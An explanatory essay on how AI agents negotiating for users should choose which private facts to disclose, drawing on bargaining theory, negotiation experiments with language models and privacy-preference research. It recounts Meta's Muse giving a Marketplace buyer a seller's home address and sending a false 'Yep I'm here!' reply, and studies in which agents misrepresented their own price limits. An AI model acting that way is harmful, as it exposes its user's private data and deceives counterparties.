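# How AI agents negotiating for users should decide what private information to reveal

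## What a negotiating agent knows and what it has to decide

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for a person as well as answering questions. It reads messages, fills in forms, and makes and accepts offers. When it negotiates for someone over a second-hand bicycle, a phone bill or a flat, it works from private information about that person, some of which would help the other side. So the agent has to choose what to reveal in every message it sends. Economists who study bargaining, and computer scientists who study how strangers can come to trust each other online, worked on versions of this choice long before language models existed. Ordinary people now hand the choice to software, and an early consumer case shows how that can go wrong.

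In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse struck a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026). Constantin summarised the evening's events from screenshots Robb posted, in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026). The buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!", which was false. The buyer left at 9:38, and he gave Robb a negative rating. Muse told Robb what had happened late that night.

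It took some weeks to establish who was at fault. David Singleton of Meta's Muse team first replied that in similar reports Meta had always found Muse following direct instructions and asking permission. Robb denied that it had asked him. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that the screenshots could not show who was right. Robb and Meta then went through the records together. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the incident to the permission Robb had given, not to a malfunction. He had entered his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. Singleton said that the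 review had found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

If that account is right, the software stayed within its permissions and still did something its user would have forbidden if asked. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, had suspected in September that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or to commit its user to meeting someone.

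### Delegated bargaining in practice

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had AI agents bargain for 69 of its employees in a week-long classified-ads market. It published the results as *Project Deal* (2026). A Claude model interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style they wanted to bargain. Each person's agent then traded on Slack, the office chat system, with a $100 budget. Nobody could step in once trading began. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary English and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, people exchanged the actual goods in person.

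Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted for real. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, though the buyer and seller were the same people.

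The participants mostly failed to notice the dollar gaps. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 was even-handed, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them. The participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and the gaps might be quite different among strangers. The failure to notice seems more likely to carry over, because a user who sees only the finished deal has nothing to compare it with. A user whose agent accidentally revealed private information during the negotiation would have the same problem.

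Some of the Project Deal agents let slip how much they could spend. One offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls and mentioned in the same message that its user had allowed it to spend anything under $5. Another began its search for a bicycle by announcing that it had up to $100 for the right one. Every agent in the market started with $100, so that remark revealed less than it would have to an outsider. Neither disclosure did obvious harm, and the second agent later bargained a $75 bike down to $65. But a tougher seller would have had good reason to hold out for a higher price.

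By the autumn of 2026 consumers could get agents like these. Paul, reporting for Reuters on the American launch of Meta's Muse on 8 September, wrote that it could send emails, sell a car and book travel on its own, and that people inside Meta worried about how it managed its access to sensitive data. Muse also negotiates bills, according to Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026), and users give it access to their inbox, calendar and payment card. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* counted Meta as the third large company to send software shoppers to online stores, after Google and Microsoft. OpenAI has since released always-on agents called dots. Businesses that may negotiate with these users are getting agents too. Three weeks after the launch, Meta announced a version of Muse for small businesses in *The Future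 Is for Everyone* (2026).

### An agent rents a flat

Any such negotiation has three parties. The *user* is the person for whom the agent acts (lawyers and economists say "principal"). The *agent* is the software. The *counterparty* is the person, firm or other agent on the other side. The company that runs the user's agent also sees a good deal of the user's information, and Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto warned in Sataua's article that data an agent has already seen cannot be taken back. That is a problem between the user and the provider, while the negotiating problem is about what information reaches the counterparty.

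Suppose the user wants to rent a one-bedroom flat, for which the landlord is asking $1,500 a month. She has connected her email, calendar and bank account to the agent and has told it what she is looking for. Among other things, the agent now knows:

- her name and phone number;
- that she would like to move in on 1 February;
- that she earns $4,800 a month;
- her passport number;
- that she has multiple sclerosis, which is why she wants a building with a lift;
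- that her present lease ends on 31 January and she has found nothing else;
- that she would pay $1,700 a month if she had to.

The $1,700 is her *limit*, the worst terms she would still accept, which economists call the reservation value. Suppose the landlord's limit is $1,400, because he would accept that rather than leave the flat empty. Any rent between the two limits leaves both of them better off than no deal, and the $300 difference is the *surplus*, their total gain from a deal. If *v* is her limit, *c* is his and *p* is the rent, she gains *v* − *p* and he gains *p* − *c*. These add up to *v* − *c* whatever the rent is, so the rent only determines how they divide the $300. At $1,500, she gets $200 and he gets $100. If he found out her limit was $1,700, he could ask for $1,690 and she would still accept.

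### Required, sensitive and strategic facts

The task requires the agent to pass on some of what it knows. A landlord needs to know a tenant's name before letting a flat, and this one also wants evidence that the tenant earns at least three times the rent.

A *sensitive fact* harms the user if it gets out, whether or not the deal goes through. Even if she rents a different flat, a thief can still use her passport number for identity fraud, and her diagnosis might still reach an employer she has not told.

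A *strategic fact* weakens her bargaining position once the counterparty knows it. Her limit, her deadline and her lack of alternatives are all strategic facts. If she walks away from this landlord for good, his knowing them does her little harm, since they have nothing left to negotiate. People ask for strategic facts openly. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*, lists "What's the lowest you'll take?" among the stock questions that any Marketplace seller gets, along with whether the item is still available.

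It would be convenient if each fact stayed in its class. Many of them move, depending on who is asking and when.

| Fact | At the first enquiry | Later on, or for another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $4,800 | Nobody needs it yet | Required for the landlord's check, but strategic as an exact figure |
| Passport number | Sensitive | Required at signing, if the landlord has to check identity |
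| Diagnosis | Sensitive | Perhaps required, if she asks him to adapt the bathroom |
| Lease ending 31 January | Strategic | Harmless once both have signed |
| Limit of $1,700 | Strategic | Still strategic when the lease comes up for renewal |

The landlord has a legitimate use for the income figure. But $4,800 divided by three is $1,600, so he can also work out from a payslip that she would pass his own test at a rent $100 higher than he is asking. The move-in date poses a similar problem. The agent can hardly arrange a tenancy without giving one, and "1 February" strongly suggests that another lease ends the day before.

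Robb's address also moved between classes, because a buyer needs to know where to go only after settling a price and a time. Even then, the need depended on how the agent had set up the sale. CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a Chinese account of the incident, reports that the seller's side told the buyer in the chat that the keyboard was for collection only, with no meeting elsewhere. Arntz recommends a public meeting place, which would have let the sale go ahead with the address still private.

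The simplest privacy setting, a list on which the user marks each item public or private, is therefore not enough. A usable instruction also has to say who may receive the information and when, and it is an open question how many such instructions anyone can write in advance.

### How facts get out

The plainest way is for the agent to *state* the fact. The landlord asks when her lease ends, and the agent tells him.

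An agent can also back a statement with proof. A *credential* is a digitally signed statement that its holder has some attribute. The user's bank might sign one stating that she earns at least $4,500 a month, and the landlord's software could check the signature without anyone calling the bank. The agent can protect each credential with a *policy*, a rule about what the counterparty must prove before seeing it. For example, the user's agent might show her income credential only to someone who has proved that he owns the flat or manages it for the owner. The buyer of Robb's keyboard could get a home address without proving anything, just by agreeing to terms for an item listed at CA$15.

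Refusing to answer can also reveal a fact. Suppose the landlord asks every applicant about long-term illness, lawfully or not, and one applicant in twenty has one. The agents of healthy applicants all answer "no", because they have no reason not to, and the agents of the others decline to answer. A refusal then lets the landlord raise his estimate of the chance that this applicant is ill from 5% to 100%. The agent hasn't mentioned multiple sclerosis, but the landlord knows almost as much as if it had. These numbers are invented and extreme, but a refusal reveals something whenever people with the secret refuse more often than people without it.

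The last route is *behaviour*, which is harder to control because the agent can't negotiate without acting. It may ask only about lifts, raise its offer by $75 within a minute of hearing about a rival applicant, or start pressing for an answer as the end of January approaches. An attentive landlord can make a fair guess at her health, her limit and her deadline from these actions, without asking about any of them.

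Security researchers use the term *inference attack* for working out a withheld fact from what someone said, refused, offered or delayed. This used to take a shrewd landlord with time to spare, but an agent can now do it for him. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reports that, in early testing, Muse could work out where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address. Muse was the user's own agent and was reading that user's accounts, but a landlord's agent could apply the same skill to every message it receives.

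### Why the agent has to know

A user can keep an agent from leaking some facts by not sharing them with it. For example, the agent doesn't need the passport number until the day of signing. Arntz sensibly advises giving an agent only the access its task needs.

The remedy fails for facts the agent needs in order to bargain. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who hopes to pay $500 for something but would go to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs the $1,000 figure to know when to accept, counter or walk away, but if the seller's agent learns it, that agent knows how much further it can push. Likewise, if the landlord counters at $1,650, the renter's agent cannot tell whether to accept unless it knows her limit. An agent that does not know about 31 January cannot tell whether she has time for another week of haggling, and one that does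 not know about her illness might negotiate a good price for a fourth-floor flat in a building without a lift. A milder example comes from Project Deal, where an agent relying on one of those ten-minute interviews bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Makers and reviewers of consumer agents see the same tradeoff between usefulness and privacy. In *AI agents can save you money*, Bisaha (2026) reported for NPR that people have to give up more privacy to get the most out of an agent. So a useful agent will usually have facts that it must act on without repeating them.

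The agent also can't check with the user every time. The user gives it a *mandate*, which defines what it may accept or reveal alone, what it must ask her about, and what she has forbidden. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse's permissions can be as narrow as a single task, service or transaction, but Meta's executives also said that people who have to approve every small action can start approving by reflex. Users may also press "Allow Always" just to stop the questions.

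That leaves the agent a lot to decide by itself. When the landlord pleasantly asks for the end date of the user's current lease, the agent has to work out whether he needs the date, what he could do with it, how he would interpret a refusal or a long delay, and whether to consult her first.

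## Working out which disclosures help the user and which cost money

An agent that told the landlord only what he strictly needs to know would protect the user's limit and her deadline, but it would cost her money in another way. Two parties who keep quiet about what they want have little to discuss except the price, and can easily miss terms that both would have preferred. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite a meta-analysis of 32 negotiation studies, which found that in one agreement in five, the two sides wanted the same outcome on some issue but failed to get it.

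A disclosure can help the parties find a better deal (value discovery, in Erdogan and colleagues' terms) while also helping the counterparty take more of the deal's value (value capture). Yang and Nyarko point out that both sides share the gains from a disclosure, but only the side that made it risks exploitation.

### A $1,000 buyer and a $600 seller

Suppose an agent is buying a laptop for a user who would pay up to $1,000, and the laptop costs the seller $600. The surplus is $400. If they settle halfway, at $800, each side gains $200.

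Now suppose the agent mentions, to speed things up, that its user can pay up to $1,000. A seller who believes this has no reason to accept $800. He asks for $1,000, and the user's share of the surplus falls from $200 to $0. The total surplus is still $400, because the two would have made a deal anyway, so the disclosure only moved $200 from the buyer to the seller.

Suppose instead that the agent says fast delivery matters. Fast delivery is worth an extra $120 to the user and costs the seller $30, so including it adds $90 for them to share. The package is now worth $1,120 to the user and costs the seller $630. A price halfway between is $875, which gives each side a gain of $245. The user pays $75 more than before but is $45 better off.

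She doesn't need half of the new total for this to be worthwhile. Let *S* be the surplus without the disclosure and *s* her share of it, let Δ be what the disclosure adds, and let *s′* be her share afterwards. The disclosure pays if

*s′*(*S* + Δ) > *sS*.

For fast delivery, she gains if 490*s′* > 200, so her share can drop from 50% to about 41% before she loses anything. For the limit, Δ is zero whenever the deal would have gone through anyway, so any drop in her share is a loss.

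Even a greedy seller who charges the full $120 for fast delivery leaves her with the $200 she would have had anyway. But telling him her preference could leave her worse off in two ways. If he would have included fast delivery for free, learning that it matters to her gives him a reason to charge for it, so the agent should ask what delivery options there are before saying which one it wants. The reason for a preference also often reveals more than the preference does. If the agent explains "she'd like it this week" by adding that "her old laptop died and she starts a new job on Monday", it reveals a deadline, which the seller can use to hold out on the whole price. In an example from Yang and Nyarko, a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch hides the launch date until the two sides have settled the price.

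Disclosing the user's priorities often helps because people differ in what they care about, so each side can give up something it values less. Disclosing the user's limits or deadlines usually hurts because it shows the counterparty how far they can push and doesn't suggest any new trade.

I say "usually" because a low limit can be worth revealing, if the user can prove it.

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) models a seller without rivals who does not know the most a buyer would pay. Suppose her limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000 and the seller has no costs. His best price is $500, so a buyer whose limit is $400 doesn't buy. If she proves that her limit is exactly $400, he charges $400 and she gains nothing. But if she proves only that it lies between $250 and $500, his best price is $250, because a higher price would lose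 him more in missed sales than it brought in. She then pays $150 less than her limit.

An unproven claim wouldn't work here, because every buyer would make it. Buyers can profit from disclosure more easily when sellers compete. In the same paper, a buyer who hardly cares which of two sellers she buys from can get better prices by proving this to them, while a buyer with a strong favourite does better to hide it. In one of the model's bad outcomes, the lone seller treats silence as a sign of a high limit, so buyers reveal everything to avoid that suspicion, and he charges each of them the most she would pay.

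### Why some good deals fail

If both sides hide their limits, some deals that would have benefited both of them don't happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can entirely prevent this. Their theorem covers one seller with one indivisible object and one buyer, under these conditions:

- each knows their own value for the object, but knows only the range and the odds for the other's;
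- the two values are independent, and any value within each range is possible;
- the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile;
- both parties care only about their expected gain in money terms;
- either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider puts in money.

Under those conditions, no set of rules can ensure that two self-interested parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only then. This holds whether they haggle, submit sealed prices or report to a coordinator.

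A buyer with a high limit gains by pretending to have a low one, so rules that get her to be honest have to leave her some profit for it. A seller gains by overstating his minimum, so the rules have to leave him some profit too. Together these profits come to more than the trades generate. If both values are evenly spread between $0 and $1,000, an outsider would have to put in about $167 per negotiation to make every worthwhile trade happen. That subsidy would be as large as the total gains, because a worthwhile trade is worth about $333 on average and only half of all negotiations offer one.

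Without that subsidy, the best possible rules in this example produce a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $250. One simple game that achieves this has both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the buyer with a $1,000 limit bids $750, the seller with a $600 limit asks for $650, and they trade at $700. A buyer with an $800 limit would bid about $617 and lose the deal, even though that limit is $200 above the seller's. Overall, 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the less valuable ones, so the loss is 16% of the possible gains.

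The theorem depends on its assumption about money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. This probably matters more for a flat that takes a third of someone's income than for a keyboard. The theorem also doesn't apply if both sides already know that some price suits them both. If both know that the buyer would pay at least $800 and the seller would take $800, they can trade at $800 without either revealing a limit.

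In real markets, many good deals fail. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) studied 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products. Among negotiations where the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, at least 37% failed for the median product. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2014) estimates that 17–24% of negotiating pairs in the wholesale used-car trade missed a good deal, losing 12–23% of the available gains. It also found that these buyers and sellers did worse than the theorem requires, so better bargaining could have saved some of those deals. An agent that guards its user's limit should still expect to lose a good deal sometimes.

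### How AI agents responded to exact information

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether more information helps AI agents trade. They ran ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, mostly against copies of themselves, and told each agent to maximise its own gains. There were three markets, each with three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values or costs. At the highest, they also knew everyone else's exactly. The middle level depended on the market:

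- **Trade.** Two agents each hold plenty of one resource and little of another, and negotiate a swap. At the middle level, each learns which resource the other values more.
- **Bargaining.** A buyer and a seller haggle over one good. At the middle level, they learn only that a mutually profitable price exists.
- **Auction.** Three buyers and three sellers each submit a single price. The highest bid meets the lowest ask, and so on down, and a pair trades if the bid covers the ask. At the middle level, agents learn how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost.

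Because the experimenters chose all the values, they could work out the best possible result. In the trade and auction markets, they measured the agents' total gains as a percentage of that maximum. In bargaining, every deal produces the same total gain, so they scored how evenly the agents divided it, using 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)², where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price. In the laptop example, a price of $800 scores 1, $900 scores 0.75, and $1,000 scores 0, as does no deal. They also scored the best offer anyone proposed, to distinguish agents that never proposed a good deal from those that proposed one but failed to agree on it.

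| Market | Model | Gains with rankings only | Gains with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

In the trade market, GPT-6 Sol already found nearly all the gains from rankings alone, and exact values mostly led it to take more for itself at the other agent's expense. In markets that gave the second agent more scope to do this, GPT-6 Sol agents with exact values made 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised their own gain but shrank the total, up from 0.63 with rankings. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing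 good swaps, and exact values helped it find them. With ten resources instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and exact values beat rankings for nine of the ten models.

The auction collapsed for a different reason. Many bids no longer covered the asks, because sellers who could see the buyers' values asked for more and nearly all the models bid lower as buyers. The submitted prices still matched buyers with sellers well enough that the trades could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. Exact information reduced total gains for nine of the ten models.

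In bargaining, exact information often led to more deals, but ones that were split less evenly. With a limit of four messages, it raised the share of negotiations in which GPT-5.1 agents reached agreement from 70% to 93.3%, while the average score of their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Other models used the information to split the surplus fairly, and with a limit of six messages, seven of the ten models did better overall. When different models bargained with each other, exact information helped every pairing if the surplus was small, but hurt the pairings that included GPT-5.1 if it was large.

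The test closest to a user's problem is one in which only one side learned the other's limit. In its shortest version, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. When the seller made the offer, knowing the buyer's limit raised the seller's average gain in all ten models, compared with the middle level of disclosure. When the buyer made the offer, the seller had little use for the buyer's limit, and sellers who knew it did no better, or did worse, in nine of the ten models.

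The study compared rules about what each agent would know, which the experimenters wrote into the prompts. Agents could volunteer more in the trade and bargaining conversations, but the study did not test their judgement about what to reveal. Its main score also counts both sides' gains, whereas a user's agent works for one side. Still, the results give that agent a reason to prefer sharing a ranking of what its user wants over a list of dollar values, because in the simple swaps a ranking was enough for the strongest models to find almost all the gains.

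### Whether counterparties exploit what they learn

A limit is useful only to a counterparty who acts on it, and language models often don't. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid was at least as high as the ask.

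With all five models, buyers got a larger share of the surplus when the seller alone learned the other side's limit. Their average share was between 58% and 70%, depending on the model, compared with between 40% and 53% when neither side knew the other's limit. Theory predicts the opposite, that a side that knows both limits will take most of the surplus. Taken at face value, the result means a buyer's agent should announce its limit.

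The offers help explain the result. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened aggressively, asking for terms beyond that limit in about two-thirds of trials. Agents that knew the limit opened more softly and conceded more, but a separate model that judged the conversations still rated most of their claims about their own limits as misleading. One seller with a limit of $1.29, for example, presented $1.95 as a fair price.

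Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar with priorities. Agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. When the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 1 is the ideal deal, and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's agent understood the list well and mostly used it to accommodate the buyer. But failed negotiations rose from 13% to 22%. If those averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment, then counting each failure as 0 cancels the buyer's gain, with the average going from 0.566 (0.650 × 0.87) to 0.561 (0.719 × 0.78).

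This should not reassure users much. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a profitable deal always existed and each model negotiated only against itself. The effect was also missing from Qwen3-8B, the small model they used in a further test, where they trained agents to make as much money as possible. A trained seller that knew the buyer's limit moved the price in its own favour by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. With the stronger method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers on average paid more than the goods were worth to them. A company that sells thousands of items a day has an obvious reason to train its agents this way.

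Some models bargain hard without special training. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. When selling, the most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps, which won it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. Such a seller can learn a good deal about a buyer's limit from her offers alone, and an agent that states the limit gives the seller that information directly. In the bargaining market of Erdogan and colleagues, where both sides had exact information, Grok 4.7 sellers who made the first offer took 98.7% of the surplus even with six messages to negotiate.

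The seller may be a human or a very short program rather than a language model, and either can respond to "up to $1,000" by asking for $1,000. The agent usually can't tell which kind of seller it is dealing with before it speaks, and it can't take the number back afterwards.

### An order for revealing facts

The agent can compare disclosures using rough guesses about probabilities. For example, the laptop buyer gains $200 from an even split. Suppose the deal fails with probability *f* if she keeps her limit private, and the seller takes the whole gain with probability *e* if she states it. Keeping the limit private is worth 200(1 − *f*) dollars to her. Stating it is worth 200(1 − *e*) dollars if that prevents every failure, and less otherwise, so it pays only when *f* is greater than *e*. Even then, the agent can usually save the deal more cheaply by raising its offer, because an offer of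 $900 doesn't reveal that she would pay $1,000.

For the renter, the same reasoning gives roughly this order, from the facts the agent should reveal most readily to those it should guard most closely. The second, third and fourth rows assume extra facts about her.

| Fact | What revealing it could add | What the landlord could do with it | When to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants a one-bedroom flat | There is no deal without it | Almost nothing | At once |
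| She would happily sign for two years | It saves him the cost of finding another tenant | Ask for a long lease without lowering the rent | Early, in exchange for a lower rent |
| She has an offer on a similar flat | He has to compete | Little, if the offer is good | As soon as she has it |
| She wants new flooring more than a parking space | They can trade one for the other | Charge more for the flooring | Early, as a ranking without dollar values |
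| She earns at least $4,500 a month | She passes his test at the asking rent | Less than with the exact figure | When he checks her income |
| Her lease ends on 31 January | Very little | Wait until she is desperate | After both have signed |
| She would pay $1,700 | It might save a deal that is about to fail | Take up to $200 a month from her | Not at all, if an offer will do |

The order changes with the situation. A renter whose limit is below the asking rent has more reason to prove that limit, and one with several landlords competing for her can reveal more about what she wants with less risk. A renter's diagnosis and passport number don't belong in the table, because the harm from exposing them doesn't depend on the rent. The agent can't calculate that harm from the surplus, so it has to learn from her how much each exposure would matter.

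## Finding out what the user wants kept private, and whether it can be specified

One way to learn this is to ask her for complete instructions before the negotiation starts. In full, they would form a rule *R* that takes five inputs and returns an action:

action = *R*(fact, recipient, purpose, what the recipient already knows, what the recipient offers in return).

The agent could reveal the fact, reveal a vaguer version of it, ask her, or refuse. For example, under *R* the agent would tell a landlord who is checking her finances that she earns at least $4,500 a month, and would tell an advertiser nothing. What the recipient already knows matters because facts can reveal more together than separately. Her job title alone gives little away, but a landlord who also has her employer's name can probably find her on the company's website. The offer matters because she might be willing to reveal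 more in return for a better flat.

Even a small version of this table would be too big for her to fill in. With 20 facts, 10 kinds of recipient and 5 purposes, the first three inputs give 1,000 cells, which would take her nearly three hours at ten seconds each. The fourth input is which of the other 19 facts the recipient already knows. That could be any combination of them, so the table grows to 1,000 × 2¹⁹, or about 524 million cells. At the same speed, she would need 166 years to fill it in, and the table still wouldn't account for offers.

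She may still be able to specify what she wants, because one sentence can fill in many cells. If signing is one of the five purposes, "Never give out my passport number until I'm signing a lease" fills in 40 of the passport's 50 cells, whatever else the recipient knows. So the number of cells matters less than whether her preferences follow a few principles and whether she can state them.

### The web's attempt to write preferences down

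In 1997 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, began a five-year project called the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. Websites would publish their privacy policies in a form that software could read, and each user's browser would compare them with her preferences. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) is an insider's history of the project. The original plan also had browsers negotiate with websites over privacy. W3C left negotiation out of the 2002 standard because it was complicated to build, companies showed little interest, and some people doubted that consumers would gain from it.

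A P3P policy described a site's practices with 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, 6 types of recipient and 5 options for how long the site kept the data. *A P3P Preference Exchange Language 1.0 (APPEL1.0)* (Cranor, Langheinrich and Marchiori, 2002) defined a companion language, APPEL, in which users could express their preferences as an ordered list of rules. The browser applied the first rule that matched the site's policy. Depending on the rule, it requested the page, made a more limited request or blocked the site, and a rule could also have it ask the user first.

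*An XPath-based Preference Language for P3P* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2003) showed how hard it was to write even a simple preference this way. Its imaginary user, Jack, lets sites use his data only to complete the current transaction and to analyse visitors without identifying them.

- Jack first writes a rule that accepts policies listing only those purposes. But a policy can contain several statements, and the rule accepts it if any one of them matches. Jack has now agreed to telemarketing that appears in another statement.
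- He tightens the rule so that everything in the policy has to match. The rule then rejects many good sites, because policies also contain other items, such as the company's identity.
- He gives up on saying what he accepts and lists the ten purposes he rejects. This works until a site invents a new purpose.
- He adds a line to block invented purposes, and finally has what he wanted.

The official APPEL document contains several mistakes in its own simple example. Agrawal and colleagues fixed these problems by replacing the language, so APPEL, rather than Jack, caused the trouble with his preference. A language model can take his original plain-English sentence as input.

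How websites used P3P is more worrying. By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer blocked cookies from third parties such as advertising networks unless they came with an acceptable summary policy. Many companies therefore published whatever would get their cookies through. Cranor and other researchers collected summary policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them. Amazon's consisted of the made-up code "AMZN", and Facebook's was at one point "HONK". Internet Explorer accepted both because it only checked policies against a list of unacceptable code combinations.

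Cranor thinks the largest barrier was that companies had no incentive to adopt P3P once government pressure eased. Out-Law News (2009) reported that Rigo Wenning, W3C's legal counsel, blamed browser makers for never showing users the information that sites had published. The working group closed in 2006, and W3C's *P3P Specification Working Group* page now lists P3P and APPEL as retired.

Neither explanation implies that people's preferences are impossible to write down. Cranor's experience suggests that users need fewer distinctions than experts do. The working group considered about three dozen kinds of recipient and settled on six, and when she later built tools for users, she found no benefit in showing them more than three. But a rule that depends on the recipient's purpose only works if the recipient is honest about that purpose. A landlord's agent may have as strong an incentive to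 promise that it will use a payslip "only for the affordability check", whether or not that is true, as Facebook had to send "HONK".

Researchers have returned to the problem now that agents act for people. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, 2026) develops a taxonomy of preferences that agents could be made to respect. It draws on privacy laws, studies of earlier tools and an audit of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms.

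### Preferences that depend on the situation

A better language wouldn't help if users had no settled preferences to express in it. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2015) reviews the evidence and concludes that people are often unsure what they want, that their concern about privacy varies with context, and that others can manipulate it.

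In one experiment they describe, shoppers at a mall received a gift card for answering a survey. Some got a $10 card that nobody could trace to them, and others got a $12 card that linked their purchases to their names. The experimenters then offered everyone a swap. Of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, but only 9.7% of those who started with the traceable card gave up $2 for anonymity. Both groups faced the same choice, so an agent that asked "Would you share your name for $2?" and one that asked "Would you pay $2 to keep your name private?" could get opposite instructions.

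People also act against their stated concerns. In another study in the review, among people most worried about strangers finding out such things as their sexual orientation, 48% had made their sexual orientation public online. Many researchers call this gap the privacy paradox. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that the behaviour is consistent with people making choices on incomplete information. Acquisti and colleagues' review offers some support for this. When a shopping search engine displayed clear information about sellers' privacy practices, most participants paid about 5% more to buy from the more protective ones. An agent could similarly explain what a landlord might do with a payslip before asking whether to send it. That wouldn't remove the gift-card effect, though, since both groups of shoppers had been told the same thing about the cards.

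Preferences about AI assistants vary in the same way. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which Wu and colleagues asked 203 American adults to set permissions for an imaginary future assistant. For each type of data and each app, they could choose to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or always refuse. The same person often let an app have their location for one task and refused it for another, and few items got the same answer from everybody.

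Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *It's My Agent, Not Me*. They recruited 169 American adults and gave each about ten of 60 scenarios in which someone breaks a privacy norm by sharing private information. In one, a person messages a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who has survived partner violence. Participants saw nine versions of each message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The least revealing version mentions only that an unnamed friend is settling into a healthier routine, while the most revealing gives her name, the park where she jogs and the support group she attends. Participants answered yes or no to each version, which produced 1,650 sets of nine answers.

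In 72% of those sets, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others, so a simple public-or-private label would have been wrong. One person's answers in two different scenarios matched on 64% of the versions, on average. Two people's answers to the same scenario, under the same conditions, matched on 59%. Both figures would have been 50% if everyone had answered by coin toss.

These numbers suggest that a short list of rules would work poorly. But the same study's statistical models found roughly twice as much variation between people as between scenarios, so an agent can gain something by learning whether its user is generally strict or relaxed. It would have to learn this from the user's decisions, because participants' age, attitude to AI and general need for privacy did not significantly predict how much they accepted overall. The study probably understates how much context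 matters, because every scenario broke a norm and none involved an ordinary disclosure, such as telling a doctor about an illness.

Guo and colleagues also told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the sender's AI assistant would send the message automatically. This didn't significantly reduce how much they accepted overall, but it made them less willing to accept identifying details. When participants were sharing information about themselves, acceptance of a message that named them fell by about 24 percentage points, for both the general and the moderately detailed versions. This suggests that an agent shouldn't just copy what its user puts in her own emails. The renter may be happy to sign her full name when she writes to a landlord herself but want her agent to leave it out of first enquiries.

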